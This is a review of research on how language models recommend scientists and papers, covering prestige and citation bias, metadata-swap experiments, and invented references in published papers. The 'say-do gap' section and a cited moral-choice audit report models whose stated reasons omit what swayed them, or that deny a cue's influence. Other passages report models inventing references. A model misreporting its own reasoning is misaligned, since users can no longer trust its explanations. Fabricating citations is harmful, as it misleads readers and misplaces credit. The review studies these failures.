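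Some prompts asked for the five or the hundred most influential physicists. Others asked for experts in a particular subfield, physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career or senior researchers, or the "statistical twin" of a named person (someone with a similar academic profile). Barolo and colleagues checked the answers against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS), which cover about 468,000 authors since 1893, and took more career data from the OpenAlex bibliographic database.

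Most of the names belonged to real physicists. More than 80% matched an APS author when the prompt asked for influential physicists or for experts in a subfield or period, but the share was lower when it asked for physicists by seniority or for twins. Some of the names that didn't match may belong to real scientists who never published in an APS journal.

The models were much worse at meeting the other conditions in a prompt. Fewer than 75% of the physicists they named for a given period were active during it. When Barolo and colleagues asked for the identifier of a paper by each expert, the models often gave one that existed, but almost never one for a paper by that person in the right subfield. Names were similarly much more reliable than numbers in GPT-4.1's references.

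The recommended physicists were more senior than the APS population and had more publications and citations. On average, they ranked at or above the 70th percentile on these measures. When the prompt asked for the top five experts or the twins of famous scientists, they ranked above the 90th percentile on average for publications and citations.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the comparison group is everyone who has published in an APS journal, including people with a single paper, and a user who asks for the most influential physicists wants highly cited ones. If anything, an average near the 90th percentile is low for a list of the five most influential, since about 47,000 APS authors rank above it. Wrong names, or names matched to a less prominent person, may have lowered the average.

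Nobel laureates made up nearly half of Gemma 2's recommendations, although they are only about 0.03% of the academic population. This result also calls for caution, because Gemma 2 returned usable lists for only three of the eighteen prompt versions. One of the three asked for the top five physicists and another asked for influential physicists of the 1950s, and Nobel laureates are sensible answers to both.

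Requests for early-career researchers are more informative, because a senior scientist is a wrong answer to them. Even the best model, Llama 3 8B, matched the requested seniority only slightly more than half the time. The models generally did better when asked for senior people, and the one apparent exception returned no usable answers to the request for senior people. A newcomer looking for younger researchers to contact would therefore get a list that includes many established scientists.

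Subfield size also made a difference. Condensed matter and materials physics has about 86,000 authors in the APS data, and physics education research has about 1,000. Of the names Llama 3 8B gave, 90% matched a real author in the larger subfield, compared with 70% in the smaller one. The training-frequency explanation predicts this gap, although physics education researchers may also be more likely to publish outside APS journals.

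Barolo and colleagues found an apparent exception when they asked models for the twin of a randomly chosen, little-known female physicist. The recommended people had an average rank near the 50th percentile and an average career of 10.5 years. The models may have adapted to the request by recommending less famous people. But they also invented more names in the twins task, and with 468,000 authors in the database, an invented name could easily match a real one by chance. Such matches would tend to be ordinary physicists, so they would also produce an average near the 50th percentile.

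### Newer models and web search

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), two of the same researchers, repeated the audit with 22 models between December 2025 and January 2026. Their paper, the second part of the *Whose Name Comes Up?* series, included larger models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested what users can do to change the recommendations.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random, made the names vary more from one answer to the next, but the lists stayed about as narrow in gender, ethnicity and career profile. If a model assigns high probabilities mostly to well-known people, more randomness may just change which well-known people it names, or produce mistakes.

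Espín-Noboa and Méndez also turned on web search for two Gemini models. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, but the recommended scientists became somewhat more alike in productivity, citations and career stage, and less diverse in gender and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that search favours people who are easy to find online, who are more often senior or based in developed countries. Search can correct a false detail about a scientist, but it won't necessarily find less prominent scientists.

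Specific instructions had a larger effect. Asking for only women brought the mix of more and less prominent scientists closer to that of the APS population, even though the prompt didn't mention prominence. It also produced the least accurate lists of any gender-related request, as would be expected if the instruction pushed the models towards people they recalled less well.

Both audits cover only physics, where a few names are famous far outside the field. A third part of *Whose Name Comes Up?* extends the design to 43 models and six disciplines, and varies the language, location and role described in the prompt.

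### Recalling a scientist's co-authors

When asked for experts, a model may name famous people either because it recalls them more easily or because the user wants them. Asking for facts about a given scientist avoids this ambiguity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez cite two earlier studies of whether models recognise individual researchers. Sandnes (2024) found no consistent pattern for GPT-3.5, but Liu and colleagues (2025) found that recognition by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 rose with citation counts.

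In a harder test, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, gave models a scientist's name and field and asked for that person's co-authors, without a web search. In line with the training-frequency explanation, they reasoned that a model should encounter the collaborators of highly cited people far more often, because an article lists its authors once in its own header, but every article that cites it may list them again.

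The study covered scientists from ten disciplines and eight world regions. Each combination of discipline and region included ten people from the most-cited quarter and ten from the least-cited quarter. Removing four people without usable records left 1,596. Everyone had more than 100 citations, so even the less-cited group was not especially obscure. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B.

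The main measure was the share of a scientist's known co-authors whose surnames appeared in the model's answer. If a scientist lists 20 co-authors on Google Scholar and five of their surnames appear in the answer, the score is 0.25. All three models had significantly higher scores for the highly cited scientists. Kalhor and Mashhadi report a difference of about a factor of two, although they describe this as both an upper limit and a minimum.

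The scoring is rather loose, because surnames needed only to be similar, so "Wang" would match "Yang". OpenAlex also lists far more co-authors per person than Google Scholar does (172 on average, compared with 15), but the score divides the number of matches by the length of the shorter of the two lists. Six matches among 172 names could therefore give a score of 6/15, or 0.4. Highly cited scientists probably have more OpenAlex co-authors to match by chance, which would exaggerate the gap. But the relative gap was similar when Kalhor and Mashhadi used Google Scholar alone, so chance matches in OpenAlex can't fully explain it.

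The comparison may also have made the gap look smaller by leaving out answers in which the model declined to respond or gave a list with no support in the databases. If such answers were more common for less-cited scientists, as seems likely, this removed many of that group's worst failures.

In clinical medicine, however, the models' scores for highly cited and less-cited scientists did not differ significantly. The same was true of DeepSeek R1 for scientists in Sub-Saharan Africa and of Mixtral for those in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may be more balanced in these areas. Medicine was also one of the five fields where the citation gap in GPT-4o's reference lists was no longer significant under the strictest control, so models may recall medical research differently from other research.

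The regional exceptions are less convincing, because each appeared in only one of the three models. Testing three models across ten disciplines and eight regions gives 54 comparisons, and a few would probably miss statistical significance even if the same gap existed everywhere. A small gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a model recalls less-cited scientists well. If it recalls few co-authors even for the best-known researchers in a region, the two groups will have similar scores because both are low.

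## Changing only the authors, venue and citation counts

Jinadu and colleagues put ten papers in a language model's prompt, much as a search tool would, and asked for the best one. Highly cited papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of the recommendations. If models favoured famous papers only because they recall them best, this preference should disappear when the candidates are supplied, because a model could then name an obscure paper as easily as a famous one.

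Those papers may simply have answered the questions better, so the researchers repeated each request with only the metadata changed.

### Ten papers with interchangeable credentials

The experiment used 250 questions, ten on each of 25 computing topics. Each question came with ten candidate papers on the same topic: three highly cited, three moderately cited, two with few citations and two recent ones from 2024 to 2026. The model had to name one paper and justify the choice in two or three sentences.

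Each question had three versions. The first used the papers' real metadata. The second swapped the metadata of prestigious and obscure papers. In one such pair, the first paper came from a major conference and had 767 citations and an author whose h-index was 167, while the second came from a minor outlet and had 60 citations and a highest h-index of 7. The third version inflated a paper's middling credentials, in one case by raising the citations from 22 to 110 and the authors' highest h-index from 4 to 77.

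To tell whether a changed recommendation was a move towards prestige, Jinadu and colleagues combined the metadata into one authority score:

authority = 0.353 × venue + 0.292 × median h-index + 0.187 × maximum h-index + 0.137 × citations + 0.031 × affiliation

The two h-index terms describe the paper's listed authors. Each term is rescaled within the topic, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. Before rescaling, top-ranked conferences count as 1.0 and preprints as 0.15.

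Suppose Paper A is a little-cited paper from a top conference, written by junior researchers, and Paper B is a widely cited preprint by better-known researchers.

| Signal | Weight | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Median h-index | 0.292 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum h-index | 0.187 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Citations | 0.137 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
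| Authority score | | 0.478 | 0.370 |

Paper A gets the higher score even though Paper B ranks higher on everything except venue. A model that follows this score therefore favours prestige in general, which is different from citation bias.

The weights come from a pilot with three small open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral). Jinadu and colleagues showed the models ten entries with the same title and abstract but different metadata, then estimated how strongly each signal predicted the choice. All five signals together predicted it only slightly better than no signals, with a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is perfect prediction. The coefficient for affiliation was slightly negative, but the weight reflects only the coefficient's size. These problems matter less because the flip rate doesn't depend on the weights, and equal weights gave almost the same results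 for direction.

### How often the recommendation changed

Across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed when the researchers swapped metadata between papers, and 21.7% changed when they inflated it. Five of the models were small and open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers class the other three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as frontier models, although they ran them without extended reasoning.

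| Model | Flip rate, swapped | Flip rate, inflated | Choice of inflated papers, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
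| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% | 1.06 |

The 39.2% flip rate is an average over three prompt wordings, two of which included an instruction to disregard prestige. With the neutral wording, which is closest to what a researcher would type, the rate was 44.2%.

The frontier models changed their recommendations least. Jinadu and colleagues also tested gpt-4o-mini, a smaller closed model, and its flip rate of 37.6% was similar to those of the small open-weight models. The difference therefore probably depends more on a model's size or training than on whether its weights are public.

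On average, pairs of the eight models picked the same paper 43.9% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Each pair of frontier models agreed more than 60% of the time. A newcomer who asks a second company's model will usually get the same paper. That paper may be the best answer, but asking the second model does nothing to spread readers across the literature.

Flip rates also differed widely by topic, from 57.8% for text summarization to 15.7% for attention mechanisms. "LLM Alignment" had the second lowest of the 25, at 27.3%. That is mildly reassuring for people who ask models about alignment, but it is based on only ten questions. One is how reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's ratings, improves alignment. Well-known papers directly answer questions like this, and a model may choose one of them regardless of the metadata. The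 result may not hold in areas of alignment where no candidate stands out. Inflated metadata changed 21.9% of the alignment recommendations, almost exactly the average for all topics.

### How much of the flip rate is noise

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some recommendations would have changed even if the metadata had stayed the same. Measuring how many would require running each unchanged prompt at least twice. Jinadu and colleagues ran every combination of model, wording, metadata and question once, at default settings, so they can't separate the effect of the metadata from this random variation.

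The noise could be substantial. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave six models identical descriptions of patients and recorded yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. For the model they studied most closely, the rate was 8.7% overall but 17.9% for a decision that came without criteria. Choosing the best of ten papers is similarly open-ended and has more possible answers, so the noise may be greater.

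A flip rate can also make a real effect look small. For a choice between two options, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise under the two conditions + (change in probability)²

Suppose a model chooses between two papers and picks the first 70% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the first paper then loses its prestigious metadata and the model picks it only 50% of the time, two runs of the new prompt will disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. The expected flip rate between the two prompts is the average of these disagreement rates (46%) plus the square of the change in probability (0.2² = 4%), which is 50%. Prestige shifted the model's choice by 20 percentage points, but the flip rate alone could suggest that it decided half of the recommendations, and comparing the flip rate with the original 42%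 could suggest that it hardly mattered.

With ten candidate papers, the extra term is half the sum of their squared changes, so even a moderate effect adds very little.

Changing a prompt can also alter a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the change in meaning. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), changing a patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical questions, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. A similar control for paper recommendations would swap the metadata of two equally prestigious papers, which alters just as much text but leaves the ranking by prestige unchanged. Even with their control, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when models had to infer people's occupations from their biographies.

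### Which way the recommendations moved

The overall make-up of the recommendations shifted a lot when metadata was swapped between papers. Noise can't easily explain this, because random changes mostly cancel out across thousands of recommendations.

| Papers, grouped by their real standing | Share of candidates | Share of picks, real metadata | Share of picks, swapped | Share of picks, inflated |
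|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Moderately cited | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| Little cited | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

The highly cited papers' share of the recommendations fell by almost 20 percentage points, although their titles and abstracts hadn't changed. This is much better evidence that metadata influenced the recommendations than the flip rate is. After the swap, each group's share of the recommendations roughly matched its share of the candidates.

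If only the metadata had mattered, the highly cited papers should have fallen below their 30% share, at least when given an obscure paper's credentials. They didn't, so the models must also have responded to something in the titles and abstracts. The highly cited papers may have been better, or the models may have recognised them. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the authors' names from ten recent journal articles and found that GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them. A model can therefore still favour a famous paper for its reputation after the metadata has been changed, so supplying the candidates doesn't fully remove the influence of memory.

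Another result fits less well with the idea that models favour prestigious papers. When a swap changed the recommendation, the new choice had a higher authority score only 40.9% of the time. Jinadu and colleagues describe scoring papers by their altered metadata. If a swap lowered the score of a model's first choice from 0.9 to 0.2, and the model then chose a paper scoring 0.5, that would count as a move up. A model that favours prestige should make many such moves. Jinadu and colleagues attribute the low figure to the swap scrambling prestige across the whole set. They may be right, but the swaps still show sensitivity to metadata more clearly than a consistent preference for the most prestigious paper.

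The main evidence for such a pull is that, with inflated metadata, 68.2% of the changes were to a paper with a higher score. When Jinadu and colleagues measured authority by citations alone, the figure was 51.4%, no different from chance. So any pull seems to come more from the prestige of authors and venues than from citation counts.

Even this pull had little effect on the models' overall recommendations. They chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. The researchers describe inflating only one of the ten candidates, which would make chance 10%, so it's unclear how they calculated the 25.6%. The share of picks going to moderately cited papers rose by only two percentage points, even though recommendations changed in 21.7% of cases.

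### What remains for frontier models

gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 picked inflated papers at 0.92 times the rate expected by chance, but the inflation may still have helped those papers. Across all eight models, moderately cited papers with their real metadata received only about 0.7 times their share of picks, so a rise to 0.92 would be a gain. A better test is to compare how often each model chose the same papers before and after the inflation.

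The flip rates for swapped metadata, 22.4% to 26.9%, are also close to the noisiest result in the clinical experiment, so noise could account for much of them. It probably doesn't account for all of them, because in all three frontier models the flip rate was 10 to 13 points higher for swapped metadata than for inflated metadata. Both rates include noise from the same model answering the same questions, so the gap is probably due to the metadata, although a swap also changes more of the prompt.

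It is therefore plausible that authority metadata affects frontier models. But the evidence falls well short of showing that it changes more than one in five of their recommendations, or that they consistently prefer the more prestigious paper.

### Telling the model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tried two instructions. In the mild one, they told the model to judge only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. In the strong one, labelled as critical, they added venues to the things to disregard and told the model to rely solely on the abstract. The table gives the flip rates for swapped metadata. Its group figures are averages across models, and those for the strong instruction were calculated from the overall rates reported for each model.

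| Models | Neutral | Mild instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| Five small open-weight models | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| All eight | 44.2% | 41.9% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction clearly helped the small models. The frontier models improved less, and gpt-5.4's flip rate fell only from 21.2% to about 20%. If much of the frontier models' flip rate is noise, they had less bias for an instruction to remove.

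The mild instruction seemed to backfire in the frontier models. Out of 750 recommendations, the number that changed rose from 188 to 217. The increase is statistically significant for the three models together (p = 0.02) but not for any one of them. The increase could also mean that the instruction made the models less consistent rather than more biased toward prestige.

The simpler of two possible explanations is that the mild instruction left out venue, the signal with the largest weight, so a model that followed it literally might have relied on venue even more. The other is that telling a model to ignore something draws attention to it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that an instruction not to mention a concept can make it more accessible to the model. This second explanation doesn't fit very well, because the strong instruction named even more signs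 of prestige and reduced the flip rate. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

Neither instruction made much difference when the metadata was inflated. Even with the strong one, the flip rate fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't help models resist inflated credentials, but if most of those flips were noise, no instruction about prestige could have prevented them.

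A lower flip rate also isn't proof of better judgement, since a model that always picked the first paper on the list would have a flip rate of zero. The flip rate lacks a comparison with what the model recommends when it can't see the metadata. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far GPT-4.1's answers were from those the model gave when the prompt didn't mention race or gender. The average distance, on a log-odds scale, was 3.85 with no added instruction, 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them.

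The instructions reduced the average differences between some groups, but they didn't lead the model to the decisions it would have made without the metadata. Hiding the metadata from a model that recommends papers avoids this problem, although it also removes information that a user may want.

### Why models stopped mentioning prestige

With the neutral prompt, 31.6% of the models' justifications mentioned some sign of authority, such as a paper's citation count. The strong instruction reduced this to 7.6%, a drop of 24 points, while the flip rate fell by only 12.9 points. Jinadu and colleagues call the difference a "say-do gap" and suggest that training affects how models explain a choice more than how they make it.

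The wording of the prompts could explain much of the gap. The strong instruction was to justify the choice exclusively by the research content, so leaving out prestige was part of the task. The prompt also required the paper's number before the justification. A model that answers in that order chooses before it writes a reason, so the reason can't affect the choice.

Noise would widen the gap too, because an instruction can reduce mentions of prestige to zero but can't reduce the flip rate below the rate caused by noise. If 20% of recommendations changed through noise alone, the part due to metadata would have fallen from about 24 points to 11, or by roughly half. Mentions fell by about three-quarters, so a gap would remain, but it would be smaller than in the raw figures.

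The count of mentions also included words like "impactful" and "recent", which can describe a paper's content or age, and it rarely picked up venue, the signal with the most weight in the pilot. The explanations were also a poor guide to how individual models behaved. gpt-5.4 mentioned authority in only 8.3% of its justifications and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 17.5%, but their flip rates were similar.

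*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch when testing whether cues in a prompt could sway models' moral choices. In some cases, a cue significantly shifted choices away from the option it encouraged. In 78% of follow-ups on these cases, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Users who want to know whether prestige affected a recommendation will learn more by changing or removing the metadata than by asking the model.

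### Affiliation and gender

Affiliation had almost no weight in the authority score, which Jinadu and colleagues take as evidence against the common assumption that institutional prestige drives bias in language models. Howell and colleagues found that affiliation did affect GPT-4o-mini's judgments when they asked it to act as a journal editor and as a reviewer. They gave it the same ten articles under 40 invented names and four real universities, and repeated each combination 50 times. Articles attributed to the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer also rejected them more often (7.2% versus 6.7%), although that result is statistically fragile.

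These findings are compatible. In the pilot for the authority score, affiliation appeared alongside venue, h-indices and citation counts, which may have given the models most of what they could have inferred from a university's name. Howell and colleagues showed only a name and an affiliation. Their effect was also so small that they needed 80,000 responses to each prompt to measure it, and an experiment that records one choice out of ten could easily miss it.

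*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to correct this. It also finds that these preferences vary with the model and with how the prompt presents the source.

In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He changed only the apparent gender of the authors. He gave four models the title and abstract of each of 660 articles from 22 fields, along with 20 to 48 papers that the article cited. He usually asked for the ten most relevant. Each cited paper appeared under invented male names in some lists and invented female names in others. He set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness and measured whether papers did better under male or female names. Random changes in both directions tend to cancel out in this measure, which avoids the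 main weakness of a flip rate.

GPT-4o favoured male names whenever the two genders were unequally represented. It selected papers about 9% more often under male names than under female ones when the name's gender was the minority in the list, but only about 2% more often when it was the majority. No model showed a significant difference in evenly split lists. This is odd if GPT-4o simply prefers male authors, because that preference should appear in even lists too.

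The two larger Claude and GPT models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet tended to favour whichever gender was more common, by about 4% in either direction. An instruction not to prefer men or the majority gender made little difference, except that it strengthened the preference for the majority when most authors were women.

All the names were invented, so fame can't explain why a model favoured the majority. If models also favour other features that are common in a list, a search that returns mostly one school of thought could further disadvantage the remaining papers. This is a conjecture, because the experiment varied only gender.

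## Which papers and authors LLM-assisted papers cite

Researchers who ask a model for references can check them, drop some and add others, so the skew that Algaba and colleagues measured in raw model output may never reach published papers. Two large studies of published papers, which share four authors, seem to disagree about whether it does. One found that after researchers began using language models, they cited work with slightly fewer citations than before. The other found signs that papers containing invented references favour prominent authors.

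### Counting invented references

Readers usually can't tell which references in a paper came from a model. References to nonexistent papers are a clue, because researchers rarely invented them before language models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

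The researchers searched for each title in two bibliographic databases and found 95.1% of them. They then removed references to non-academic sources, repaired titles that their software had misread, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

A reference that still has no match may be real, because databases omit some papers and software misreads some titles. Those errors also occurred before ChatGPT, and the share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented.

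If 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now, then about ten of every 14 references now unmatched are ordinary errors and four are invented. The method can't identify which four.

By August 2025 the excess of unmatched references had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences, law and humanities. It rose fastest from mid-2024. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of references were unmatched, which suggests that their authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking every one.

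To find out who received credit, the researchers linked author names in arXiv references to the profiles of real scientists. They accepted a link only if the citing paper resembled that scientist's work. Invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a profile. When they did match, the scientists they named had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

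These figures are estimates because the unmatched references include both invented references and ordinary errors. In the example above, each unmatched reference has a 4/14 chance of being invented. If the unmatched references listed authors with 20% more publications on average than typical authors, and the ordinary errors listed typical authors, the invented references would have to list authors with 70% more, since 4/14 of 70% is 20%. This calculation magnifies small differences, and it would be misleading if the kinds of ordinary errors had changed since 2022.

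Still, the result fits the training-frequency explanation. But a reference with an invented title doesn't cite any real paper, so even a strong skew in these references has little direct effect on which papers people read.

### The real references in the same papers

Real references matter more than invented ones because they are far more common and lead readers to actual papers. An author who took one invented reference from a model probably took some real ones too. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the valid references in papers containing apparently invented references with those in control papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. The first group's valid references also went to more productive and more highly cited authors than the control papers' references did.

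The researchers call this support "suggestive", and there are good reasons for caution. They couldn't tell which valid references a model had supplied, so they had to compare whole reference lists. The papers also differed in who wrote them. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on control papers, and small teams were more likely to cite invented work.

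Newcomers might cite prominent people even without a model, because those are the names they know. They also have fewer papers of their own to cite. An established researcher might use five of forty references for their own little-known papers from the same project, while a newcomer uses them for standard works by other people. Comparing each author's references before and after 2023 would help separate these effects from the model's, but many newcomers had written nothing before then.

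Zhao and colleagues suggest that real references recommended by models probably account for more of the shift in credit than invented ones do. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that invented references exist.

### The same authors before and after adoption

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors' work before and after LLM adoption, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for its characteristic vocabulary in later abstracts. An author counted as an adopter from the first paper that passed their threshold.

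They then compared the change in adopters' references with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Adopters cited 11.9% more books, and their references were 0.379 years younger and had 2.34% fewer citations. The results varied by archive.

| Archive | Books cited | Age of references | Citations of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 14.1% more | 0.436 years younger | 4.29% fewer |
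| bioRxiv | 7.8% more | 0.222 years younger | 0.80% fewer |
| SSRN | 2.5% more (not significant) | 0.422 years younger | 0.92% fewer (not significant) |

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that language models lead researchers to a more diverse body of work. But the papers that adopters cite have only slightly fewer citations, which could be because they are newer. If a typical reference is eight years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, one that is 0.379 years younger would have 4.7% fewer citations. Adopters may therefore have cited papers that were as highly cited for their age as before, or even slightly more so.

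The result is still hard to reconcile with heavy use of a model's raw suggestions. Kusumegi and colleagues averaged the logarithm of citation counts, which limits the influence of a few very high counts. If an author replaced a tenth of their references with papers cited twice as often, the average on this scale would rise by about 7%. The adopters' average fell slightly, so they probably took few references from memory-based models, rejected many of the famous papers those models suggested, or changed their citing in other ways that offset the models' bias toward highly cited papers.

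*LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the team evaluated only citations they could confirm as real. As in the reference-list experiments, excluding invented references should make the remaining references look more famous, so it can't explain the fall.

Kusumegi and colleagues also analysed reading habits using 246 million views and downloads on arXiv. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which combined GPT-4 with web search. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing then began to open 26.3% more books, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited.

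This comparison has the advantage of not depending on detecting LLM-written text. But the records show only that someone arrived from Bing, not that they used the chatbot, and the release may have changed what people used Bing for. The result also concerns a tool with retrieval, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of skew in references that models write from memory.

### Why the two studies can both be right

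Kusumegi and colleagues counted how many citations the cited papers had, while Zhao and colleagues looked at the records of those papers' authors. A new paper by a famous scientist may have very few citations, so citing it lowers the average in the first study and raises it in the second. The same reference list could therefore produce both results.

The studies also detected different kinds of LLM use. The first study would count a researcher as an adopter even if they wrote every reference unaided and only asked a model to polish the abstract. The papers in the second study contained references that apparently nobody had checked, so their reference lists probably include more suggestions copied straight from a model.

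The data on adopters' citations end in June 2024, just as the steepest rise in invented references began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this rise came after the first wave of AI-assisted writing because later tools could search for literature and generate citations automatically. If researchers first used models for prose and only later for references, data ending in June 2024 would miss most of the effect on citations. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that newer tools could amplify, alter or reverse what they found.

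Tools available at the same time can differ in the age of the articles they cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared syntheses by three tools against a set of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The median publication year was 2015 for the full set, 2012 for the articles cited by Codex, 2016 for those cited by NotebookLM, and 2017 for those cited by Claude. An average across all LLM-assisted papers could hide opposite effects like these.

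### Broader topics, but not necessarily less famous papers

Some studies find that LLM-assisted papers cite more widely, but these studies measure the range of topics or fields, not the popularity of the cited papers. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used a classifier to identify LLM-assisted papers among 69,209 health informatics articles. These papers cited more references, on more varied topics, than other recent papers. This doesn't show that they cited less popular work, because a reference list can cover many topics and still include only the best-known paper on each.

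LLM-assisted papers also more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries, who might have cited differently from other authors even without a model.

*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) avoids some of this problem by following the same authors in the same fields. It uses about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024 and estimates how much of each text resembles language model output. Articles with more AI-like text already cited a wider range of fields in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The link then weakened, and the estimated effect on the paper's measure of breadth fell from 1.28 in 2021 to 0.46 in 2024.

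Some of the link between AI-like text and broad citing must therefore come from something other than chatbots, such as a standardised writing style that is more common in certain kinds of papers. This makes a simple comparison between LLM-assisted and other papers much less informative.

### Reaching strangers

A model could also change who gets cited by suggesting strangers' papers where an author would have cited colleagues. *Citing Less Critically* tests this with an experiment rather than by detecting LLM use in published papers. The researchers took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025, hid the sentences containing citations, and had six models write replacements and name the papers to cite.

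The study measured the distance between citing and cited authors in a network of 2.1 million researchers. A distance of 0 means a self-citation, 1 means a direct co-author, and 2 means a co-author's co-author. The average distance was 3.40 for human citations and between 3.65 and 3.89 for the models'. The distance was 0 or 1 in 7 to 10% of cases for human citations and in 0.5 to 1.6% for the models'.

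The study's design made this apparent wider reach almost inevitable. The prompts gave the paper's title, venue and year and the text around the citation, but not the authors' names, and the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models had no good way to identify the authors' colleagues. A chatbot may lack the same information when a researcher pastes in a paragraph, so the effect could still occur in practice. The researchers could calculate distances for only about a quarter of the human citations and at most the same share of the models' citations.

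Models generally cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller when the citation expressed disagreement, and two models then chose less-cited papers than humans did. Models also wrote fewer citations that disagreed with earlier work. When the human sentence contrasted or disagreed with earlier work, the model's replacement supported the work it cited in 12.5 to 31.1% of cases.

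If authors let a model replace some self-citations with references to other, well-known researchers, their reference lists would shift towards prominent people. This could connect the laboratory results to those from published papers. But inexperienced authors who have little work of their own to cite would produce a similar shift, so we can't tell from the published lists alone which happened.

### Citing the same papers

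Average citation counts can also stay flat while everyone cites the same few papers. Alemohammad and colleagues showed how in another laboratory experiment, in which models chose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty. The pool's 120 papers all concerned knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, so the pool excluded classics and unknown work.

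The eleven models came from three companies but chose very similar sets of papers. They tended to choose papers on core methods or theory over applied work. Pooling the choices of all eleven models with equal weight removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists.

GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when other models paraphrased the titles and abstracts. It also still preferred the same titles and abstracts when the researchers gave each one a different invented author, year and place in the lists. A model could therefore concentrate citations on certain papers without information about how famous they are, and Kusumegi and colleagues' measure might not change if this happened.

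However, the effect depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the thirty papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than expected by chance. The effect might be weaker in published papers, because many have long reference lists, and Feng and colleagues found even longer ones in LLM-assisted papers. But a real author chooses from thousands of papers, so even a long list leaves most of them out.

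### What authors keep

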